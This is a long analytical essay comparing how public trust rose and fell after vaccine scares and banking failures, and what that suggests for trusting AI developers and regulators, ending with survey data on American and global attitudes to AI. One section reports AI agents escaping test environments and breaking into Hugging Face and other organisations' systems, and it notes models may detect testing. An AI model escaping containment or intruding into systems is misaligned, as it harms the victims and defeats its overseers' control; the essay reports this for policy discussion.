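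For almost nine years the government neither recommended the vaccine nor withdrew it. A short pause to examine the reports would have been easy to defend, but after so long a parent could reasonably have guessed that officials were hiding a danger. Local authorities also stopped sending families individual notices during the suspension. Some girls probably missed the vaccine because nobody had reminded them, so coverage is an imperfect measure of trust.

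The table compares Japan with three other countries in the study.

| Country | Coverage before the scare | Lowest coverage | Coverage in 2024 | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% | National information campaign, 2017–2019 |
| Ireland | Above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% | Public campaign with a broad alliance of health groups, 2017–2019 |
| Colombia | Above 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% | Investigation in 2015, then a slow effort to restore confidence |
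| Japan | 70–80% | Below 1% | 39% | Suspended its recommendation, 2013–2022 |

Two Brazilian states responded at different speeds to similar reports of illness after vaccination. In 2014 eleven girls in the state of São Paulo reported headaches, fainting and paralysed legs after being vaccinated. Neurologists and psychiatrists examined them promptly and decided the symptoms were psychological. The girls recovered, and the state's vaccination coverage held up in the long run. In the state of Acre, dozens of girls reported similar symptoms in the same year, but serious cases did not enter the official reporting system until 2018, and the health ministry did not order an investigation until 2019. Coverage there fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023. Acre had more cases and differs from São Paulo in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap.

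Ellingson and colleagues relied on accounts by people who had worked on the vaccination programmes, and they left out the United Kingdom because a scare there did not disrupt coverage. Their study therefore can't show how often a scare does little damage, but it suggests that the official response affects the recovery in coverage more than the initial fall. Danish coverage halved even though the authorities kept recommending the vaccine, but it later recovered, while Japan's stayed near zero for years.

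These recoveries are good news only because the vaccine was safe. The Danish campaign relied heavily on stories from women who had had cervical cancer or its early stages. Such stories can remind parents why the vaccine matters, but they give no information about its side effects, and a company could run an equally moving campaign for a dangerous product. Ireland had better evidence because it had passed its reports of side effects to the European Medicines Agency, which compared how often certain illnesses occurred in vaccinated people with how often doctors would expect them without the vaccine, and found no difference.

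### Rare clots and different decisions

In early 2021 doctors in several European countries noticed that a few people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed a dangerous and very unusual combination of blood clots and a low platelet count. Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France and Italy did so a few days later. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency said the benefits still outweighed the risks, and on 7 April it listed the clots as a very rare side effect. By the end of March the British regulator had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses.

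Governments drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Britain kept using the vaccine but offered adults under 30, and later those under 40, an alternative. Germany mostly restricted it to people aged 60 or over, and Denmark dropped it from its programme in April. Each decision could be reasonable, because the danger from COVID-19 rises steeply with age, and a country with few infections and plenty of other vaccines loses less by giving one up.

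The pauses seem to have damaged the vaccine's reputation. In a YouGov poll in mid-March, 55% of Germans and 61% of French people thought it was unsafe, up about 15 and 18 percentage points from February. In Britain, which had not paused it, 77% thought it was safe. But many Germans had doubted the vaccine before anyone reported clots, and the poll preceded Britain's own restrictions, so the countries' handling of the clots does not explain the whole gap between them.

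Denmark reacted most strongly of these countries, yet about three-quarters of Danes were fully vaccinated by the autumn of 2021. They had other vaccines available, and they had seen their government give up a useful vaccine over a risk that the Danish Health Authority put at about 1 in 40,000 vaccinated people. If anything, that gave them a reason to believe officials who said the remaining vaccines were safe.

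In the four cases, the amount of harm was a poor predictor of how much confidence people lost. Cutter's vaccine paralysed children, yet the programme recovered, while coverage in Japan collapsed over a vaccine that investigators cleared. The loss of confidence depended partly on how authorities responded, but also on how much people feared the disease, whether they had an alternative, and whether politicians stood to gain from the scare.

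### What bad news does to trust

Officials who learn about a side effect may be tempted to play it down so that people keep getting vaccinated. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested whether that works through experiments on more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring statements about a vaccine, while others read open descriptions of its features, which were good in some versions and bad in others.

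People who read an open account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Petersen told Aarhus University that disclosing bad news openly leads to hesitancy based on reasons, so officials can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having, which is harder with people who feel misled.

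The experiments recorded what people said soon after reading a message, so they cannot show whether the extra trust would lead more of them to accept a vaccine later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tried to measure part of that later effect. They showed 328 British adults either a government announcement that sounded certain about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked or one that stated the uncertainty. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell more among people who saw the confident version than among those who saw the uncertain one. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation. These differences are modest, but a real scare may involve many such contradictions.

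An AI developer faces the same choice when it describes a model's alignment. Sounding certain could win some users, but even the developer cannot be sure that its model is aligned, and the developer would lose more trust if the model later misbehaved.

Expressing doubt is not always honest. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had cited decades of research showing that vaccines do not cause autism, Scientific American reported, but the new version called that claim not evidence-based. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a team led by the psychologist Robert Böhm tested the new wording. Their survey had 2,989 American participants, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, and the revised text raised doubts and lowered people's intention to vaccinate. The CDC had created doubt that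 the evidence did not support, whereas the drawbacks in Petersen's messages were the kind that a trial could reveal.

### When the agency changes and the vaccines do not

The CDC rewrote the page under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines who became US health secretary in February 2025. In June he had dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the agency on vaccines, and in August the White House fired the CDC's director.

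The health research organisation KFF has regularly asked Americans whether they trust the CDC at least a fair amount to provide reliable information about vaccines. The share who did fell from 63% in September 2023 to 57% in July 2025, 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. No vaccine failed during that time. People were reacting to news about the agency, and perhaps to what politicians they liked or disliked said about it.

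Some of the loss of trust was reasonable, because an agency that contradicts a large body of research without new evidence gives people good reason to doubt what it publishes next. But early in 2025, before most of the changes had happened, trust rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, so many people in both parties were evidently judging the agency by who was in charge.

A regulator that took decades to become reliable can become less so within months of an election, just as supporters of the new government may come to trust it more. This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to rely on a competent AI regulator.

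Parents who stopped trusting the CDC could turn to other sources of vaccine advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccination schedule, and several states began to issue joint recommendations. The academy and the states could do this because the evidence about vaccines was available outside the CDC.

### Trials, reports and compensation

Vaccine manufacturers usually register a trial's plan before it starts, which makes an inconvenient result harder to hide, and they normally publish the findings in a medical journal. Other scientists can then disagree with a regulator without repeating the trial.

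Even trials with thousands of volunteers are too small to detect very rare side effects, so health agencies also collect reports after a vaccine is in use. In the United States, anyone can submit a report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System or download its data. In 1999, reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies led officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine less than a year after its approval. Further studies confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

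Open reports can also start a scare, because people fall ill after vaccination for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Suppose 1 million girls are vaccinated, and an illness normally affects 10 in 100,000 girls a year. About 8 of them would develop it in the following month even if the vaccine had no effect, and newspaper coverage of those cases could alarm the public. To find out whether the vaccine caused any of them, researchers need to know how many girls received it and how common the illness is among girls who did not.

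Compensation matters because a safe vaccine can still injure a few people. In 1958 a California jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but had to pay two injured children anyway, because it had sold a vaccine that gave them polio. Fear of lawsuits later drove several companies out of the business, and in 1986 Congress set up a no-fault system in which families file claims with a special court. For each vaccine, an official table lists injuries and how soon they must appear. If a child's injury fits the table, the court presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For other injuries, the family has to prove that the vaccine was the cause, but it never has to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards.

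Such a system is fair in the way Hansson wanted, since people who accept a small risk partly for the good of others do not have to bear the harm alone if it occurs. It may also reassure parents, but it cannot keep their trust by itself. Japan's HPV scare came decades after the country set up a no-fault scheme for routine vaccines. Protecting companies from lawsuits also removes one of their reasons to be careful, so the system depends on regulators who can find faults without lawsuits.

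AI has parts of the first two supports and almost nothing of the third. Developers publish safety reports on many of their models, but they mostly choose the tests themselves and don't have to register them in advance. Unlike vaccine researchers, outsiders can test a released model cheaply and without endangering volunteers, though the model may detect that it is being tested.

Reports of harm from AI are patchier. The independent AI Incident Database publishes reports from the public but draws heavily on the news. The European Union's AI Act and a California law that took effect in 2026 both require reports of serious incidents, and the California law also lets the public submit them. Neither law creates a public database of individual reports like the American one for vaccines. Outsiders also rarely know how often people used a model or what would have happened without it, so they cannot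 tell whether eight bad outcomes point to a problem with the model or are a coincidence. The developer has the usage figures and could publish them.

No country has a general no-fault fund for people harmed by AI. Under new European product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. They generally still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts may presume this when the technology makes it too hard to prove. A fund like the American one would need a table of injuries that AI systems are known to cause, and nobody has the records to write it. Even with a good table, a levy on developers could pay for wrong diagnoses or emptied bank accounts but would probably be far too small to cover a catastrophe.

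## Bank supervision and official assurances about hidden risks

Bank customers also rely on official assurances about something they cannot inspect. A bank lends out most of the money people deposit, and its customers cannot check which borrowers will repay. Supervisors can examine the loans, and sometimes tell the public that a bank is sound. It often becomes clear within months whether they were right, so banking is a good place to study when people believe such assurances and whether they are justified in doing so.

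### Why a run can be rational

Even professionals find banks hard to judge. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) reports that bond-rating firms disagree more about banks than about any other kind of company except insurers. It also cites Flannery, Kwan and Nimalendran, who found that banks' profits were smoother and more predictable than other companies' and concluded that banks were not especially opaque. But their measures of bank opacity rose sharply in the 2008 financial crisis, so banks seem to become hardest to judge during a crisis, when people most need to know their condition.

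A depositor may also have good reason to take her money out of a bank she believes is sound, as the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983. Suppose 100 people have each deposited £1,000. The bank has £10,000 in cash, plus loans that will bring in £100,000 if it waits for borrowers to repay, so it can eventually pay everyone. If it has to sell the loans quickly, though, buyers will pay only £70,000 for them.

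If 30 people withdraw their money, the bank can pay them and still have enough for the rest. If 34 withdraw, it has to sell so many loans cheaply that it can no longer repay the other 66 in full. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can raise only £80,000, so the first 80 people get all their money and the last 20 get nothing. Anyone who expects more than a third of the others to withdraw should therefore try to withdraw before them, even if she knows that every loan is good.

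A false rumour can ruin a healthy bank in this way, and an assurance that people believe can save one. AI is different because public confidence in a model does not affect whether it is aligned.

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which big American banks would survive the recession, and supervisors tried to find out with a stress test. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis and whether its capital could absorb the losses. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which a bank loses before its depositors lose anything.

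*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) describes how the stress test worked. Supervisors imagined a recession in which house prices fell another 22% in 2009. Each of the 19 largest banks estimated its own losses over two years, starting from loss rates the supervisors suggested. More than 150 supervisors, economists and other experts then examined these estimates, asked for confidential data and made their own projections. Because they examined all the banks at once, they could challenge any bank whose figures looked implausible compared with the others'.

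Supervisors published the results for each bank on 7 May, although they normally keep their examinations secret. According to the Federal Reserve's report *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the hypothetical recession. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a larger share than American banks had lost in any two years since 1920, including during the Great Depression.

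Ten of the 19 needed more capital. The shortfall was $185 billion based on their position at the end of 2008, but asset sales, other deals and good earnings had since reduced it to $74.6 billion. The ten had a month to produce a plan and until early November to carry it out, and the Treasury was ready to provide capital to any that could not raise enough privately. That November the Federal Reserve (2009) reported that they had added more than $77 billion.

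### How investors used the results

Peristiani and his colleagues studied the share prices of 18 of the 19 banks (the other was not publicly traded). They looked for abnormal returns, which are rises or falls that the wider market does not explain. Shares barely reacted when the government announced the test or when it explained the methods.

Investors reacted in late February, when the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, indicated that the government would not use the stress test results to nationalise banks, and the Treasury explained how it would provide capital. Share prices rose at the banks that later turned out to need capital but did not change significantly at the others. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak more than two months before the results were published.

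When the results came out, shares in the weak banks rose again, perhaps because the banks' capital shortfalls were smaller than investors had feared. To check this, the researchers used the rise in each bank's shares in February as a rough measure of the shortfall investors expected. Among banks with similar expected shortfalls, shares did worse in those with larger actual shortfalls. So investors had known which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were.

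All three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. Share prices can show that investors found the figures informative, but not that the figures were right. Some of the calm also came from the government's promises. The cost of insuring the weak banks' debt fell sharply in late February, which suggests lenders were relieved to hear that the government did not plan to take the banks over.

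### Irish banks and Dexia

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated a stress test of 91 banks and published the results in July 2010. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, according to its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reported that some analysts had expected a shortfall of up to €90 billion.

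Many investors worried that a European government might not repay its debts, but the EU bank stress test assumed that none would default. It applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading. BIS's *EU bank stress tests* (2010) points out that banks held the vast majority of their government bonds in another part of their accounts, where the test left their value unchanged. Even so, bank shares rose by 2% on the first trading day after the results.

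Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the EU stress test, but by November they were waiting for a rescue, as Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010) reported. Ireland agreed to an €85 billion bail-out, and one of its conditions was a new test of the Irish banks.

For the new test, the investment firm BlackRock examined the banks' loan data and estimated losses as far ahead as 2040. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Measures Programme* (2011) concluded in March 2011 that four banks needed €24 billion. Allied Irish Banks alone needed €13.3 billion, eight months after passing the European test. The bail-out agreement had already set aside €35 billion for the purpose.

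The bad news seemed to help at first. A few days later, a speaker told the Irish parliament that deposits at the country's main banks had improved significantly (Oireachtas, 2011). The interest rate on Irish government bonds also fell from 10.3% to below 10%. But it rose to about 14% in July as the wider euro crisis worsened, so the frank assessment of the banks had not made investors trust the Irish state.

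The second European test, also in July 2011, covered 90 banks. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) found that 20 would have failed on their end-2010 figures. But banks knew the test was coming and raised about €50 billion in capital between January and April, after which only eight failed, with a shortfall of €2.5 billion. The test was useful before the results came out because it gave banks a reason to raise capital.

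Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, easily passed its 2011 stress test. Its capital fell from 12.1% to 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets in the simulated crisis, and the pass mark was 5%, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011). That October, Belgium had to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and the European Commission (2011) approved the purchase to preserve financial stability. Belgium, France and Luxembourg later guaranteed up to €45 billion of the remaining group's borrowing.

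Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported that the Commission defended the test by arguing that conditions had worsened since July. That was true, but a stress test is meant to find out whether a bank can survive worse conditions. Dexia depended on short-term borrowing and ran into trouble when lenders withdrew. The test mainly measured whether banks had enough capital, not whether they would run out of cash.

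### What made an assurance worth believing

| Test | Banks short of capital | Shortfall | Public money available | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 10 of 19 | $74.6 billion | Treasury capital for any of the banks that needed it | The ten banks added over $77 billion by November |
| Europe, July 2010 | 7 of 91 | €3.5 billion | Depended on the country | Two Irish banks that had passed needed rescue within months |
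| Ireland, March 2011 | 4 of 4 | €24 billion | €35 billion from the bail-out | Confidence improved briefly |
| Europe, July 2011 | 8 of 90 | €2.5 billion | Depended on the country | Dexia, which had passed, needed rescue in October |

The tests differed in several ways at once, so they cannot show exactly how much each difference mattered. But publishing more detail was evidently not enough to reassure investors, and in 2011 it helped outsiders see why they should doubt the verdict. That year's European test came with more than 900 pages of data, and bank shares fell after its release. Insurance Journal's *Stress Test Puts Banks’ Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (2011) explains that analysts could use the data to run a harsher test, which could add at least €40 billion to the banks' capital needs.

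Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared American and European tests from 2009 to 2013. The 2011 test was the only Europe-wide one to produce a significantly negative market reaction. They concluded that how authorities organise a test can matter more to investors than the pass mark or the amount of data. The comparison covers only a few tests, and the euro crisis was also moving share prices.

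The severity of the tests mattered mainly because of what they left out. The American scenario was not extreme in every respect. For example, it assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, below the actual figure of 9.3%. But it covered the losses investors feared most, those on mortgages and other loans, whereas both European tests left out a government default. The European Banking Authority said its scenario was in line with the European Union's commitment to prevent one. Supervisors could hardly have assumed a default without casting doubt on that commitment.

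Money also affects whether officials can safely be honest. The Treasury could provide capital, so the American supervisors could say that ten banks needed it. The bodies that ran the European tests had small staffs and could not force a bank to raise capital, according to *Banking's Final Exam*. They depended on national supervisors, some of whose governments could barely afford a rescue. Announcing a huge shortfall might have started a run that nobody could stop.

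Investors learned nothing from a bank's pass if supervisors would have passed weak banks as readily as strong ones. Outsiders could judge how likely that was, without inspecting any loans, by asking whether the test covered the danger people were worried about and what officials would have done if many banks had failed. The same questions would help outsiders judge an AI regulator's claim that a model is safe. A regulator would be under pressure to declare a model safe if hospitals depended on it and the regulator had no way to replace it.

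### Insuring deposits

Deposit insurance protects depositors even if a bank's supervisors are wrong. The United States introduced it nationally after thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, and it now covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account. Someone with $10,000 in an account has no reason to join a run and doesn't need to judge the bank's loans. The insurer rarely has to pay when the insurance prevents a run, but it does have to pay when a bank has really lost the money.

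Britain's deposit insurance was less generous when the mortgage lender Northern Rock got into trouble. It covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90% of the next £33,000, so a customer with £20,000 could lose £1,800 and might have to wait months for the rest. On 14 September 2007 the bank announced that it needed emergency support from the Bank of England. The regulator said it considered the bank solvent, but customers queued outside branches across the country.

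Customers had reason to queue even if they didn't think the regulator was lying, because queuing took a few hours and staying at home could cost them a large part of their savings. Three days later the government promised to guarantee all existing deposits at the bank, and the queues soon disappeared. The guarantee worked where the assurance had failed because customers no longer had to decide whether the regulator was right.

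The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was much faster. The bank served technology companies, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 its unrealised losses on the largest group of these bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its total capital, and its published accounts included the figure. Few customers seem to have paid attention until the bank announced on 8 March that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed more capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

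Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses earlier, but their findings were confidential and they had been slow to make the bank fix the problems. Stress tests would not have helped much. The bank was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's annual test, and the harshest scenario in the 2022 test assumed very low interest rates, so the test would have missed the main danger.

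The American government protected all the bank's deposits two days after it closed, including those above the insurance limit. In both cases, officials had to extend the insurance after a run had begun. This may have prevented runs elsewhere, but it also gave large depositors less reason to choose careful banks. Ordinary deposit insurance has the same effect on a smaller scale. Insured customers stop watching their banks, so supervisors have to watch more closely.

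### What could do this for AI

Deposit insurance can fully repay a saver whose bank loses her money, but no payment can compensate someone whom an AI system has killed. For such harms, the nearest equivalent would be a precaution that keeps people safe even if the system is misaligned.

A hospital could, for example, keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system for several weeks, and an electricity company could use safety switches that no software can override. Patients would then depend less on the developer's assurances. They would still have to trust the hospital's preparations, but those are much easier to check than a model's alignment. The hospital could turn the system off for a day while outsiders watched whether staff could still treat everyone.

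Such precautions would also make it easier for regulators to act. When American regulators close a bank on a Friday, they can often move its insured accounts to another bank by Monday, so they do not have to keep a bad bank open to protect its customers. A regulator could similarly require a developer to show, before wide release, how its most important users would switch to another system or to human staff. The replacement system should not share the first one's faults, or switching might achieve little.

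These measures would not stop a model from helping a terrorist make a dangerous virus. Other precautions could, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. But no precaution would do much against a system that could get around it. If such a system could do irreparable harm on a large scale, nothing could protect the public the way deposit insurance protects depositors, and people would need much better evidence of the system's alignment before its release.

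### Madoff and the warnings nobody checked

Officials can also give an assurance without meaning to. Bernard Madoff claimed to earn his clients steady profits by trading shares and options, but he was paying old clients with new clients' money. When he confessed in December 2008, their statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. Several came from Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had wanted him to design a product to compete with Madoff's. Markopolos concluded that Madoff's profits were impossible. In 2005 he sent the SEC a list of about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's strategy would have needed more options than existed on the exchange he claimed to use.

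The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had examined Madoff's business three times and investigated it twice without ever properly checking whether his trades were real. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that kept records of share trades. He expected them to call and discover the fraud, but they never checked the account.

SEC staff had discounted Markopolos partly because he was a competitor and might want a reward. Those motives were a good reason to check his claims rather than ignore them. Like the short sellers who doubted Enron's accounts, he had an incentive to look hard for a fault. A phone call to the clearing house could have shown whether he had found one.

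Madoff told prospective investors that the SEC had examined him, and the inspector general found that this gave him credibility and encouraged more people to invest. An official examination that finds nothing can therefore do harm if outsiders do not know how little the examiners checked. An AI developer could use a superficial assessment to gain credibility in the same way.

After the fraud came out, people also stopped trusting advisers who had no connection with Madoff. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used the locations of Madoff's victims to compare communities that the fraud affected to different degrees. Residents of affected communities withdrew money from other investment advisers and put more in banks. Advisers there were also more likely to close. Clients withdrew less from advisers who offered services that can build trust, such as financial planning.

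Some residents may have withdrawn savings because Madoff had left them short of cash, but the rise in bank deposits suggests that many wanted somewhere safer for their money. News of how badly the SEC had supervised Madoff gave investors everywhere the same good reason to trust advisers less, yet people with victims nearby reacted more strongly. Gurun and colleagues found evidence that distrust spread through social networks, so people seem to have responded to what happened to their acquaintances as well as to what the fraud revealed about regulation.

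### Enron and the reform of auditing

Arthur Andersen depended on Enron for income, whereas the SEC's examiners did not depend on Madoff. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed Enron's risky accounting and whether to keep the company as a client. They decided to keep it, and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

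Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its employees. An audit is worth paying for only if investors believe it, so Andersen could not survive once investors stopped believing its audits.

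Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else after five years. It gave the job of choosing and paying the auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors' work.

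The board gave investors a way to learn about auditors from someone other than the companies that pay them. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The accounts in those 46% were not necessarily wrong, but investors had less reason to rely on them than the auditors' signatures suggested.

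The act left companies paying their own auditors, and it could not stop auditors from preparing for inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, some of them from a board employee who hoped to work for the firm. They used the lists to try to improve the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If the scheme had worked, investors could have learned little about KPMG's other audits from good inspection results.

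## What publics say they would accept from AI

Most evidence about public trust in AI comes from opinion surveys, because losing confidence in an AI developer doesn't always change what people do. They may have to keep using its system at work, or may not know that their hospital uses it. American surveys are especially useful because some pollsters asked the same questions before and after the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed a series of alarming failures.

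### What people learned in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At the end of the month Anthropic said its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. The Australian case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

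On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that its practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

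OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. If that is true, it gives people reason to worry about the other developers but little reason to trust OpenAI. The claim of deception could matter more to the public than the break-in did, since people tend to judge dishonesty more harshly than incompetence. But all the surveys described below predate Bonta's suit.

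### Who should set the rules

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. It also found that 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. According to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, interviewers spoke to 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. The poll ended two days before the White House accord, so the answers do not reflect reactions to it.

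Other polls that autumn found similar worries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

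Americans have little confidence in the politicians who would have to oversee AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 49% trust neither party to handle AI. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. People can, without contradiction, want the government to have a power and doubt that its current leaders will use it well.

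*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, respondents put international scientific organisations first, government agencies a close second, independent scientific organisations third and AI companies fourth. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. However, *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites another survey in which Americans also trusted independent experts more than the government or industry.

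### Checks people want before release

Support for independent checks was already very high before the Hugging Face disclosure. On 13 July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of 1,690 adults wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky one. Only 9% thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly meant to protect the public.

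A question about medicine came closer to the case of an AI system known to be reliable. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked people whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a sign of distrust in AI, but people may also have assumed that two readers would catch more mistakes than one, or wanted somebody they could hold responsible.

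Proof that an AI system is aligned would address only some of the public's worries. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A perfectly aligned system might reassure the 33%, but the 52% would also want to know whose orders it obeyed.

### How wording changes the answers

The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Quinnipiac gave people the option of slowing down, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. 47% wanted to slow down, 14% to continue at the same pace and 5% to speed up, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The two polls asked about different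 kinds of AI a year apart, but some people who say "stop" would probably settle for "slow down" if offered the choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

Questions about human extinction have the same problem. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from this that most Americans believe this risk exists. But only 33% told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high. These figures do not conflict, because someone could reasonably be concerned about an AI catastrophe they think is very unlikely.

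Roser compared five surveys that used random samples. He left out polls of people who sign up to answer questions online, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample. The table shows four of his five surveys, including the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | Question | Negative | In between | Positive |
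|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the United States over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

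The share of Americans with a positive view of AI is 9% or 42%, depending on the question. Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all four surveys, so that finding is much more reliable than any single percentage.

### Outside the United States

People in many other countries think better of AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 country samples whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted people into eleven groups by their other values and social position, and the share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. People who were optimistic about science and technology in general were especially likely to view AI favourably.

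People may view AI favourably without trusting those who govern it. Flanders and Nungsari point out that some people may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to control it, and others because they distrust the people it might replace. For example, someone who thinks local officials take bribes might prefer software to decide on her permit. The World Values Survey cannot distinguish these motives.

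A 2025 survey of 47 countries by Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Wealthier countries generally have stronger regulators, so trust in AI is evidently a poor guide to how well a country regulates it.

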